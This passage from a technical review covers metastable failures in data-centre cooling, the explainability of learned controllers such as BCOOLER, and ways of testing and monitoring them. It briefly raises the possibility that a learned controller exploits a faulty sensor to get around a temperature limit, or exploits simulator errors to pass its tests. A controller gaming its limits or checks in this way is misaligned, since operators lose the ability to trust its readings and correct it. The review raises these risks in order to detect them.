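Huang and colleagues give a threshold for safe operation:

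$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L \times w_C}$$

$C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity, $w_L$ is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and $w_C$ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If users' software may retry a failed request twice, one request can become three, so $w_L$ is 3. If feedback does not reduce the capacity, $w_C$ is 1, and the system is certain to recover only if its normal load is below a third of its normal capacity. Operators usually run above this threshold because idle capacity is expensive. In the public incident reports that the team studied, retries sustained more than half of the failures, and in over 55% of cases engineers recovered the system by cutting the load.

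Those cases come from software, but a cooling failure in Sydney fits the pattern. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels* reports Microsoft's account that on 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles away and the resulting voltage dip shut down chillers at several of the company's data centres. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not, and staff went from roof to roof restarting them by hand. By the time they reached the last five, the chilled water was so warm that a protective device stopped the chillers from starting, because running on warm water could damage them. The servers kept heating the water, and without the chillers it could not cool.

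Staff began shutting down the remaining servers remotely at 11:34 UTC, almost three hours after the voltage dip. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, this let the water cool enough for the chillers to start, and they were running again by 12:12. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the dip was the trigger that reduced capacity, a feedback loop kept capacity low after the dip ended, and operators recovered by cutting the load. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that he had been involved in another incident in which hot water kept chillers from starting.

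One objection is that the failure began with an ordinary fault. The chillers had not commanded their pumps to start, and a Microsoft executive said that the automatic restart should have worked. Huang and colleagues would count that fault as a second trigger, and 45% of their cases had more than one trigger. A more important difference is that overheated servers eventually switch themselves off and stop producing heat, so a cooling failure can end by itself, although customers lose the use of those servers. Users may keep retrying a failed website indefinitely.

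A chiller plant's vulnerability depends largely on whether its chillers can restart before the water gets too warm. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) show in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* how engineers can model the conditions under which a software service becomes vulnerable, and a heat balance can do part of this for cooling. Suppose a hall puts 1 MW of heat into 10 cubic metres of chilled water, and its chillers will not start once the water is 10 °C above its usual temperature. With the chillers off, the water takes seven minutes to warm that much. If a controller has been saving energy by running the water 3 °C warmer, the water reaches that limit in five minutes. A chiller that needs six minutes to restart would then be locked out, though it would have recovered at the usual water temperature.

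Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, broaden the idea beyond overload. They look for loops in which each part would stabilise the system on its own, but its corrections disturb the other parts. In one of their cases, a failure at a large gaming platform, the number of active servers oscillated.

The room is metastable if its seven cooling units ignore temperature errors smaller than 1 °C. An error of 0.9 °C causes no reaction, but an error of 1.1 °C starts swings that keep growing. If the units reacted to every error, any disturbance would start these swings, and the room would be unstable rather than metastable.

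Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose, as a general remedy, postponing any action that could upset other parts of the system until it has settled. The waiting times in ASHRAE's chiller sequence do much the same. The software engineer Marc Brooker had already objected that Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their idea, because such problems were well known in control systems (Brooker, 2021). The Sydney case supports his view, but safety reviewers can still use the newer work to ask what would stop the plant from recovering after the trigger has gone.

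### Fast workloads and slow cooling

AI training changes the heat load much faster than a cooling plant can follow. The processors in a training job calculate and then exchange results almost in step. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when the processor pauses to communicate. A processor can go from idle to full power in two or three seconds, according to *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*.

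*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how these power swings add up across a site when one job occupies most of the processors, and explores software that smooths them. Malik reports that some operators run dummy calculations to keep the power steady. This protects the electrical equipment but also produces heat.

Swings lasting a few seconds probably do little to the cooling plant as a whole, because metal and coolant average them out. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* treats cooling power as a delayed and smoothed version of computing power. *Inter-Area Oscillation Damping in Data-Center-Integrated Power Systems* (2026) simulates a 700 MW data-centre load on a test grid and finds that the cooling plant is too slow to help damp grid oscillations of 0.1 to 2 cycles a second, although the battery-backed power supplies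 can. Cooling that slow is also unlikely to amplify these oscillations.

These are models, and *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) notes that synchronised measurements of cooling power in AI data centres are rarely public. Malik reports that power swings make some cooling systems malfunction or wear out. This is a reason for caution, since individual pumps and drives can be damaged even if the water temperature hardly changes.

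Workload changes that last for minutes are more dangerous for control because they match the cooling plant's delays. If a job alternates between five minutes of heavy work and five minutes of light work, and the cooling responds five minutes late, the racks get the most cooling when they need the least.

In the simulator *DataCenterGym* (2026), placing a job heats the hall, which makes a PID loop increase the cooling, and sustained heat slows the processors. Cooling and computing also share an electricity supply, so extra cooling can leave less power for jobs.

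Slowing hot processors reduces their heat, which normally limits overheating, but *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that this protection acts on averaged readings and can miss the sharpest peaks. Processors in a training job also wait for one another, so one overheated rack could slow the whole job and reduce the heat from every other rack. A cooling controller that measured only total power might then reduce cooling everywhere, including at the hot rack.

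Processor, scheduling and cooling controls act at very different speeds. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives about 50 milliseconds for changing a processor's frequency, 6,000 times faster than a cooling decision every five minutes. A scheduler works at speeds in between and can create its own common-signal problem. If it sends every waiting job to the coolest rack, that rack soon becomes the hottest, while the cooling controller is still responding to where the jobs were. None of these works reports such a cycle in a working data centre, so for now it is only a plausible hazard.

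Electrical disturbances are better documented. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reviews events in which power converters and their loads set off oscillations across a facility or the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites the Virginia event of 2024 in a discussion of fast swings in AI power demand, but that event began with a fault on a transmission line.

Simulations may not reveal such problems in advance. Malik reports that NERC examined models of more than 33 GW of operating data centres and found that about three quarters of the models did not adequately represent how the sites behave when conditions change.

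### What learning adds, and what it can remove

All these routes exist in conventional plants. The simple model works the same way whether an engineer chose $g$ or a neural network learned it. An engineer can look up the gain of a PID loop, but the effective gain of a learned policy varies with conditions and can change whenever the team retrains the policy.

BCOOLER's output can also jump when two groups of settings have almost the same score, because a tiny change in one reading can switch the choice from one group to the other. In a PID loop, by contrast, a small, gradual change in the error produces a small change in the command. BCOOLER reduces the risk of jumps by drawing most of its candidates from close to the current settings.

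A single decision by BCOOLER or by Zhan and colleagues' policy can cover a dozen or more settings, so one bad prediction can move several fans, pumps or valves the wrong way at once. Separate control loops with their own sensors tend to go wrong independently. A conventional supervisory sequence also commands several machines at once, but only in combinations that an engineer has specified.

A learned controller can choose combinations of settings that nobody has tried. Luo and colleagues explain that the old rules always made the same choice in the same situation, so many settings hardly varied in the records. Even a month of varied operation could cover at most about a thousandth of the combinations on a coarse grid. Most untried combinations are probably harmless, because plants usually respond smoothly to small changes. The risky ones combine settings that are each safe alone, such as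 warm water and low flow.

Learned controllers may also run closer to the limits, since keeping unused margin uses extra energy. Engineers can do the same with fixed rules, but an optimiser searches for spare margin every few minutes and will find any that the designers forgot to protect with a constraint.

A controller that commands every unit can, however, divide one correction among them. In the simple model, this means setting $gN$ to 1, which removes the error in one step. In a two-week field comparison by Zhan and colleagues, hot-aisle temperatures clustered around 30 °C under the learned policy, but around two values, 29 and 31.5 °C, under the PID loops. Efficiency also tended to improve as the policy took over more units. This is fairly strong evidence that joint control removes some conflicts in normal operation, although the controllers were tested one after the other. Linear model-predictive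 control also plans for many units together, so this coordination does not require a neural network.

Joint control is also hard to scale. Naug and colleagues simulated the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, which has 25 coolant distribution units on a shared water system. They found that training a single agent did not work well. Training several agents centrally did not work well either, because the system was too large and its parts only weakly connected. They instead used independent agents for the cooling towers and the racks. Each agent's decisions affect the other, but the agents do not coordinate, so their actions can conflict again.

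Training agents together can help when it is feasible. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Carbon-Efficient Liquid-Cooled Data Center Clusters* (Sarkar, Naug and colleagues, 2025) simulated one agent that moves computing work between three sites and others that postpone it within each site. Adding a separately trained agent at the lower level cut emissions from 3,515 to 3,512 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Training all the agents together cut them to 3,435 tonnes. The comparison covered only the shifting of computing work, so it does not show whether training cooling and scheduling agents together would stop them working against each other.

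## Why decisions are hard to explain, and what explanation methods offer

An operator who fears that a learned controller is about to start a cascade may have only minutes to decide whether to switch it off, and could easily mistake a correct setting for a fault. In the BCOOLER trials, the controller sometimes correctly set a chiller to 47 °F (8.3 °C), even though the plant had to supply water no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C).

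Luo and colleagues trace the decision to two temperature sensors that disagreed. The limit applied to a master sensor in the supply pipe, but each chiller follows its setpoint using its own sensor. The chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor, so a setpoint of 47 °F gave exactly 45 °F at the master sensor, while 45 °F would have given 43 °F, colder than necessary. By the estimate Lin and colleagues cite, the higher setpoint would save about 4% of the chiller's power.

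"Correct" here means correct according to the master sensor, and Luo and colleagues do not say which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read too high, the water was at 45 °F. If the master sensor read too low, the water was at 47 °F and the controller was exploiting a faulty sensor to get around the limit. The readings would be the same in either case, so someone would have to check with a third thermometer.

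### Where the opacity comes from

For this decision, it would be easy to see that BCOOLER predicted a temperature of no more than 45 °F at the master sensor, but its predictions would not show why it predicted water 2 °F colder than the setpoint.

A network can also predict well for reasons that are useless for control. When Luo and colleagues varied the settings fed to early versions of their networks, the predictions often did not change. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use accurately from the sensor readings alone. A network that ignores the settings makes the same prediction for all of BCOOLER's candidates, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

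The team fixed this by restricting the inputs to each part of the network. For each group of predictions, they started with the few settings that directly affect it and added a handful of sensor readings. They accepted that this sometimes made the predictions less accurate. Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of tower-water pumps affects energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. The team solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own control and discarding the old controller's records, which were about ten times as plentiful.

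An explanation method applied to the earlier networks would have shown, accurately, that the pumps barely affected the networks' predictions. An engineer who concluded that the pumps were unimportant to the plant would have been badly misled. The same caution applies to every method below, because they all describe the model, not the equipment.

Some decisions depend mainly on BCOOLER's constraints rather than its neural networks. The facility managers who helped write these constraints had never had to state such limits so exactly. When the team compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional rules, they found several cases where the rules had chosen settings that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. An operator might have looked for the reason in the network, when someone had set a limit too tightly. A log of which constraint removed each candidate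 setting would let operators find the reason without interpreting a neural network.

Explanations of BCOOLER also go out of date quickly because it is retrained daily and the plant keeps changing. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up in their heat exchangers and regain it when cleaned. Engineers also made several changes during the trials to the software that turned BCOOLER's settings into equipment commands. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor would turn the 47 °F setpoint from a good decision into a breach. Anyone explaining a past decision therefore needs the exact version of the networks, as well as the readings and constraints at the time. They also need to know whether BCOOLER was exploring, because a random draw would then be part of the reason.

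### Dividing the decision among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a decision. The most widely used version, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. For input $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

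Here $v(S)$ is the controller's output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have reference values, such as typical ones. The term in brackets is the change in output when input $i$ also takes its actual value. The fraction weights these changes so that $\phi_i$ is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be switched from reference to actual values.

Suppose that a simple controller chooses the chiller setpoint from two inputs, the cooling load and the gap between the sensor readings. The reference case has a heavy load and no gap. The numbers are invented.

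| Sensor gap | Load | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °F | heavy | 43 °F |
| 2 °F | heavy | 45 °F |
| 0 °F | light | 44 °F |
| 2 °F | light | 47 °F |

With two inputs there are only two orders to average:

$$\phi_{\text{gap}} = \tfrac12\big[(45-43)+(47-44)\big] = 2.5 \qquad \phi_{\text{load}} = \tfrac12\big[(44-43)+(47-45)\big] = 1.5$$

The sensor gap accounts for 2.5 °F of the difference between 43 and 47 °F, and the light load accounts for the other 1.5 °F. This breakdown would help by directing the operator's attention to the sensors, but it leaves out the 45 °F limit and gives no reason to think that 47 °F is safe.

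The result also depends on the reference. If the sensors had disagreed for months, an analyst who took typical values from recent records would use a gap of 2 °F as the reference. The calculation would then start from 45 °F and attribute all of the remaining 2 °F to the light load and none to the sensor gap, even though the controller and its decision were the same.

A real controller would probably receive the two temperatures separately. They normally rise and fall together, but the calculation mixes the actual value of one with the reference value of the other, and that combination may never occur in the plant. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant, Causal SHAP, that accounts for such dependencies and gave better results in one robotics study. Software can also only sample the subsets of BCOOLER's 50 sensor readings, because there are about $10^{15}$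 of them. Explaining BCOOLER's final choice would require a new search through the candidates for each sampled subset.

The best test on industrial equipment among these studies used a compressed-air system, which resembles a chiller plant in that several machines share one load. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for three 30 kW compressors in a simulation based on two weeks of factory data. On a representative day, the compressors used about 4% less energy under this controller than under the installed one. The team then compared SHAP with the gradient, a simpler measure of how much the output changes when one input changes very slightly.

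Both methods ranked air pressure first in every set-up and the demand forecast second in most. They disagreed when the controller ran three compressors with a three-step forecast. SHAP gave the current output of compressor 1 more weight than the first forecast value, and the gradient did the opposite. When the team applied SHAP to a controller that had barely started training, compressor 1 ranked as the most important input. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a controller performs reasonably well. The odd ranking could have been a sign that this controller was poor, but it would have been hard to recognise as one because SHAP also ranked compressor 1 unexpectedly high in the fully trained version.

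Two features of this test limit what it can show about single decisions. The rankings are averages over many artificial situations, and two methods can agree on average but disagree about the decision that worries an operator. The team also explained only the sum of the controller's outputs, so the attributions would not show a decision to move load from one compressor to another, which leaves the sum unchanged. For a controller with 12 settings, like BCOOLER, many of the interesting decisions are trade-offs like this.

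In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) reject SHAP for reinforcement learning altogether. They argue that a policy depends on sequences of states and actions, so adding up separate contributions gives unstable results. They do not report testing this, and the broad agreement that Bezold and colleagues found is some evidence against it.

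Butt and colleagues instead removed one input at a time, retrained a controller for a building's battery and measured the change in profit, but this method has problems too. Without humidity, the profit of their best controller fell from €568 to €33, while removing the building's electricity demand raised it to €591. It is hard to believe that humidity matters so much to a battery, even though it may partly stand in for sunshine, and another of their controllers earned more without it. I suspect that much of this is variation between training runs, and in any case a retrained controller is not the one that made the decision.

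A simpler method is to vary one input and hold the others constant. Bezold and colleagues fixed the air pressure and increased the forecast demand from zero to far more than one compressor could supply. At low pressure, the controller ordered more air as demand rose, in steps that suggested it was starting additional compressors. For the 47 °F decision, the same method would show the setpoint rising with the sensor gap. The method covers only one or two inputs at a time, so the engineer must first guess which ones matter.

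### Trees that imitate or replace the network

The usual way to make a decision tree imitate a policy is to run the trained network on many situations, record its choices and fit a tree to them. For the 47 °F decision, a tree might test whether the sensor gap is above 1 °F and then whether the load is light, and end in a "leaf" that sets 47 °F. This is close to how an engineer would explain the decision.

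But ordinary trees compare one input at a time with a threshold. A tree given the two temperatures but not the difference between them would need a long series of tests to approximate that difference, and the simple reason would be hard to spot. Bezold and colleagues also warn that such imitations may work well only where training data are plentiful. A tree would then be least reliable in unusual conditions, when operators most need an explanation.

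A small decision tree can perform nearly as well as a neural network on a small control problem. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) describes trees that imitate a neural network. The network chose one of five power levels for a heat pump from four inputs, such as the hour and the outdoor temperature. Each tree was built one test at a time, always by extending the leaf whose choices differed most from the network's. In a two-week simulation, the larger trees, with up to 31 tests, earned rewards close to the network's. A tree for a chiller plant with 50 inputs and 12 settings needs far more than 31 tests.

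In the larger studies, the cost of using a tree varies widely. The table shows how each tree performed when it took over control.

| Study and task | Measure | Conventional | Opaque | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, Pittsburgh | kWh saved in a month | 0 | 129.6 | 149.6 |
| An and colleagues, Tucson | kWh saved in a month | 0 | 32.5 | 71.8 |
| Butt and colleagues, battery | Profit gain, € | 0 | 568 | 29 |
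| Naug and colleagues, cooling towers | Reward | 360 | 397 | 370 |
| Naug and colleagues, server cabinets | Reward | 1,697 | 1,722 | 1,695 |

The most encouraging result comes from *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024), which simulated heating in a five-zone building through January weather in two cities. Its decision trees saved more energy than a leading opaque controller, probably because such controllers search at random for good settings. In one test of a similar controller, the heating setpoint for the same moment and weather could be 15 °C or 22 °C, each with a chance of more than 10%. An and colleagues ran the search many times for each situation and trained the tree on the most frequent result. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing the randomness, which would help an opaque controller too.

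By contrast, Butt and colleagues' tree kept about 5% of the profit that the neural network earned by charging and discharging an office building's battery. The tree had at most five levels and could only charge, discharge or do nothing, while the network could choose any current within a range. A second tree, fitted to imitate the existing controller, did €1,420 worse than that controller. This suggests that the trees were too crude, so the result is weak evidence that readable control must lose 95% of the benefit.

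Naug and colleagues report that, in their simulation of data-centre cooling, the tree's reward was 7% below the network's for the cooling towers and 2% below for the server cabinets. These shortfalls are better judged against the network's gain over conventional rules. If the tests were comparable, which is uncertain because the baseline comes from a separate experiment, the tree lost about three quarters of that gain for the towers and all of it for the cabinets.

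A tree that performs well may still be a bad explanation of the network. In the cabinets, the tree and the network earned similar rewards, but the coolant temperatures they chose differed by an average of 4.4 °C. An operator who used the tree to understand why the network chose a particular temperature would often get the reasons for a quite different one.

A tree can also be too large for anyone to hold in mind. The cooling-tower tree has 1,695 nodes and is up to 17 levels deep, and the larger of An and colleagues' trees has 3,291 nodes. A person can still follow the path to one decision in a minute or so, and a computer can check the whole tree. An and colleagues used software to examine every leaf for rooms that were already too hot or too cold. In the Tucson tree, 88 of the 1,646 leaves would not have called for heat in a cold room, and the software replaced their setpoints.

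### The smallest change that would have mattered

A counterfactual explanation answers the question "what would have had to be different?" For a policy $\pi$ and a situation $x$, the method looks for

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(x') \neq \pi(x)$$

where $d$ measures how far the alternative situation $x'$ is from the real one. In the invented example, one answer is that the controller would have chosen 44 °F if the sensors had agreed. This is probably the most useful explanation that any of the methods gives for the 47 °F decision, because it tells the operator what to check.

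That isn't the only answer, because the controller would also have chosen 45 °F if the load had been heavy. An operator who saw only this second answer would never look at the sensors. Which change is "smaller" depends on how the designer of $d$ weighs 2 °F of sensor disagreement against a change in load. The condition $\pi(x') \neq \pi(x)$ is also too loose for a controller with many settings. A tiny change in one reading might move a pump's flow slightly, which would count as a different decision but explain nothing, so someone has to specify which differences between decisions matter.

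Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, measured how practical such methods are. They trained a controller with 38 inputs to move bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. They applied four counterfactual methods to 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered most. Every method found a counterfactual explanation for 99 of the 100.

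Three of the methods search through situations that the controller could reach in the simulator. All their answers were physically possible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds. The fourth uses a neural network that generates altered situations directly. It takes less than a millisecond per answer after about 16 hours of training, but 18% of its answers were impossible, such as a station with more bicycles than it can hold. Its answers also changed about 26 of the 38 inputs on average, too many for a person to learn much from.

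A search of 35 seconds would be fast enough for a chiller plant that acts every five minutes, but too slow for a rack that overheats within a minute. The search methods also need a simulator that can start from any situation, and Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants. The generating network would avoid this problem, but if engineers retrained it after each of BCOOLER's daily updates, it would be out of date for 16 hours a day.

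### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can turn numbers into sentences that an operator can read quickly. Naug and colleagues trained language models to imitate their cooling policy and explain its actions in ordinary language. One of these models controlled the simulated plant better than the original policy. However, a controller may still be opaque even if it gives reasons for its actions.

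The published examples are a reason to doubt it. In one, three groups of servers were at about 42, 41 and 38 °C. The first two were each producing roughly 47 kW of heat, and the third 32 kW. The controller sent 41% of the coolant to the third group, which was the coolest and least loaded. According to the language model's explanation, this was "targeting demand". The explanation also described the temperatures as tolerable, although two of the three were above 40 °C, the top of the study's ideal range. A human expert who reviewed the explanation accepted its account of the temperature setpoint but criticised it for not giving a reason for the split between the groups. The expert did not point out that the reason it did give, "targeting demand", was wrong.

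In the second example, the controller sent 61% of the coolant to group 2, which had the highest heat load. The explanation was that group 2 was relatively cool, so the controller could redirect cooling towards hotter or busier groups. On the most natural reading, this reverses what happened, yet the expert called it "one of the better examples".

The team published seven further explanations. Three of them single out a group for extra coolant when another group received slightly more (one percentage point in each case). One gives the wrong flow rate. Nine examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the team chose which ones to publish, and anyone could have found the errors by comparing the text with the numbers beside it.

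One of the experts' criteria for judging these explanations was "faithfulness", which meant agreement with the observed readings and the action. A deeper problem is that an explanation can meet this criterion and still give the wrong cause. For the 47 °F decision, a language model might write that the load was light and that warmer water saves energy. Both statements would be true, but the explanation would leave out the faulty sensor, which the operator most needs to know about.

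To check whether a stated reason is the real one, an engineer has to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes. If the light load were the whole reason, closing the sensor gap would make no difference, but in the invented example it would lower the setpoint from 47 to 44 °F, so the stated reason would be incomplete. An engineer can run this check on a saved copy of the controller, and it works equally well when the language model is the controller. A model that has learned both to choose settings and to write explanations may produce the two in unrelated ways. A written reason is therefore only a guess about the cause until someone tests it, but it is useful because it gives the engineer something definite to test.

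### Whether explanations improve decisions

None of the control studies above measured whether explanations helped operators make better decisions. Butt and colleagues considered tests with people out of scope, Gajcin and colleagues list the lack of such tests as a limitation, and Naug and colleagues only asked experts for their opinion. The nearest evidence, from factory inspection, is mixed.

The best result is from *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Workers who saw the AI's decision with a heat map of the image areas that led to it did better than those who saw only the decision. The heat map was meant to help workers follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, which a cooling operator also has to do.

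Other studies are less encouraging. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, participants looked for faulty chocolate bars in a simulated factory. Highlighting the relevant areas made them faster, but its effect on their errors depended heavily on whether the AI and the highlights were accurate. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of such image explanations and finds that the explanations can help but quite often have no effect or even make performance worse.

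A heat map is also easier to check than most explanations of cooling decisions, because the worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a scratch. An operator who learns that the sensor gap contributed 2.5 °F can't tell whether that is reasonable without checking the sensor. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of factory systems, argues that attributions make sense to data scientists but rarely give operators anything to act on, and that operators need instructions suited to their role. In the 47 °F case, "compare the chiller's sensor with the supply sensor before switching to manual" would be much more useful than a bar chart.

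Counterfactuals have a mixed record with users as well. Gajcin and colleagues cite earlier work in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of a controller. But *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a driving simulation, with explanations of what the controller could have done differently, and the explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. The task required them to reason about long chains of events, which also make a cooling cascade hard to follow. Trained operators might do better, since they know their plant.

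An experiment on cooling could follow the design of *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), in which researchers secretly overrode a controller's decisions at ten points in each task and asked participants to report anything abnormal. A cooling version should also include decisions that look wrong but are right. Operators might see the 47 °F setpoint once with the sensor gap and once after recalibration, when it would breach the limit. If explanations work, operators should accept the setpoint in the first case and reject it in the second. Counting only the faults they caught would favour an explanation that made them suspicious of every decision.

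### Explaining an opaque controller or building a readable one

Researchers have long disagreed about whether engineers should explain opaque models or instead use controllers that people can read from the start. An and colleagues favour readable controllers for buildings. When a decision tree is in control, the path through the tree is the actual reason for the decision, so there is no need for a second model that might misrepresent it. Engineers can also repair a tree by editing a leaf, whereas correcting a neural network usually means retraining it, which may change other decisions too.

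Butt and colleagues disagree, arguing that their trees cannot replace the neural network because it uses forecasts in ways the trees don't capture, such as charging the battery at night for the next morning. They would still prefer the tree to the existing controller if the operator wanted something simple and transparent. The disagreement is partly about whether to compare the tree with the neural network or with the existing controller. A readable controller that loses most of a learned controller's advantage may still be better than the existing one.

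I think the case for readable control is stronger than these numbers suggest, at least for data centres, because the energy at stake is a modest share of the total, while an outage is expensive. The comparison with small trees is also too narrow to judge readable control in general, since Lazic and colleagues' linear model is readable but isn't a tree. The main counterargument is that a plant with 50 inputs may need thousands of rules, and people can read a controller of that size only one decision at a time.

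Engineers can also learn better rules from an opaque controller and write them down. Luo and colleagues found that the conventional rules kept the temperature of the tower water fixed, while BCOOLER usually made it colder. Colder water took more power in the cooling towers but saved even more in the chillers. The team could see this by plotting the setpoints against total power for similar weather and loads. An engineer could put much of the improvement into an ordinary rule, though the rule would lack some of BCOOLER's finer adjustments.

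A slow feedback loop could make the 47 °F decision without any learning. It would read the master sensor and raise the chiller's setpoint until the supply water reached 45 °F. The setpoint would settle at 47 °F while the sensors disagreed and return to 45 °F after someone recalibrated the chiller's sensor, and any control engineer could explain why. But if the master sensor were the faulty one, the loop would be just as wrong as BCOOLER.

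## Detecting a bad decision before and during operation

Operators can catch a bad decision without being able to explain it. Engineers can test a controller before it commands any equipment, and monitor its inputs, commands and results while it runs. Each check misses some kinds of error, and an alarm helps little if it comes too late or sounds so often that people ignore it.

### Testing what the networks have learned

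Luo and colleagues found through unit tests that BCOOLER's early networks were ignoring the settings. In software, a unit test is a small automatic check of one behaviour. Here, each test takes a recorded situation, changes one setting while keeping everything else the same, and compares the resulting change in the prediction with the change engineers expect. One test starts from a chiller setpoint of 42 °F (5.6 °C), moves it half a degree Fahrenheit up or down, and checks the predicted change in energy use. Another switches from two chillers to one at low load, which should save energy.

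The expected values came from engineers' knowledge and from plant records, which the team filtered so that weather and load were similar. The team settled on a few dozen such relationships and generated so many tests from them that nobody could read every result. They therefore combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\;\frac{\left|\Delta^{\text{predicted}}_{d,r}-\Delta^{\text{expected}}_{d,r}\right|}{n_r}$$

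Here $r$ is a relationship, $d$ is a recorded situation, $\Delta$ is the change in the prediction, and $n_r$ is roughly the usual size of the effect, so that large and small effects count equally. A lower score is better, and this score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

An average can hide one serious error. Suppose there are 30 relationships and model X has an error of 0.2 on each, for an average error of 0.20. Model Y has an error of 0.1 on 29 of them and 2.0 on the last, for an average error of 0.16. Y has the better average, but a network gets an error of 2.0 when it predicts an effect of the right size in the wrong direction. Engineers could guard against this by also rejecting any model that fails a test related to safety.

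The tests can miss problems in two other ways. They change one setting at a time, so they don't detect settings that are harmful only in combination. Some of the expected values are based on records made under the old rules, which covered a narrow range of settings. Engineers also have to repeat the tests after every retraining, which for BCOOLER means every day.

### Searching a simulation for failures

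Engineers can use unit tests to check the networks and a digital twin to test the whole controller. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a twin of a real data centre, trained many policies in it and discarded those that wasted energy or broke limits. Their design also tries each proposed action in the twin before it reaches the plant, and an engineer can review the result. In the twin, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C. The case study does not report any live control.

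The twin matched the plant's records closely, with average errors of 0.5% for the temperature of the returning chilled water and 1.1% for chiller power. Those records cover normal operation, so the match is weak evidence of how well the twin would reproduce a fault. The policies were both trained and tested on this twin. If it wrongly showed warm water to be safe, a policy could learn to exploit that error and then pass the test because of it.

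Meta checked its simulator against an extreme event, the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when temperatures stayed below freezing for ten days and fell to −2 °F (−19 °C). The simulator started from the conditions at one midnight and ran for 15 days with only the outdoor conditions, the server load and the setpoints for temperature and airflow as inputs. Its average error for the supply air temperature was 0.5 °F (0.3 °C). On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3 °F (0.7 °C).

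This is good evidence that a physics-based model can handle weather it has never seen. But the test was easier than it looks, because a working control loop held the supply air near its setpoint in both the building and the simulation. In a cascade, that loop may itself fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that averages can hide poor accuracy at the extremes. In its toy example about network delays, the simulated average is 18% too low, but the 95th percentile is 33% too low.

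Someone still has to choose which faults to simulate, and a search program can do part of that job. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, in which a second learned agent chooses disturbances that make the controller fail. The agent looks for the likeliest route to a failure, which amounts to solving

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{subject to a failure by step } T$$

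where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $p(x_t)$ is its probability. For a cooling plant, the disturbances could include sensor errors, load jumps and pump trips. Suppose that a pump trip with a probability of 1 in 10,000 causes overheating by itself, and that a sensor error (1 in 100) causes it together with a load jump (1 in 50). The combination has a probability of 1 in 5,000, so the search would report it first, although an engineer might have tested only the pump.

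Engineers have used this method to find likely routes to a mid-air collision in a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) cites work that fed such failures back into training and produced safer controllers for braking assistance and cruise control. Published searches of this kind on cooling plants are hard to find. The digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer that Naug and colleagues released would be a reasonable place to start, because it takes server heat and weather as separate inputs that a search could vary.

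Failures become harder to find in simulation as the controller improves. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) notes that detailed simulations need a lot of computation and that well-trained controllers seldom fail in them. If one simulated day in 10,000 ended in failure, a random search would need about 30,000 simulated days for a 95% chance of finding one. A guided search should need fewer, but finding no failures would still not prove that the controller is safe.

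The result also depends on the probabilities that engineers supply. In Virginia in 2024, one failed lightning arrester caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. If engineers treated dips as independent events, such a sequence would seem almost impossible, and the search would be unlikely to try it.

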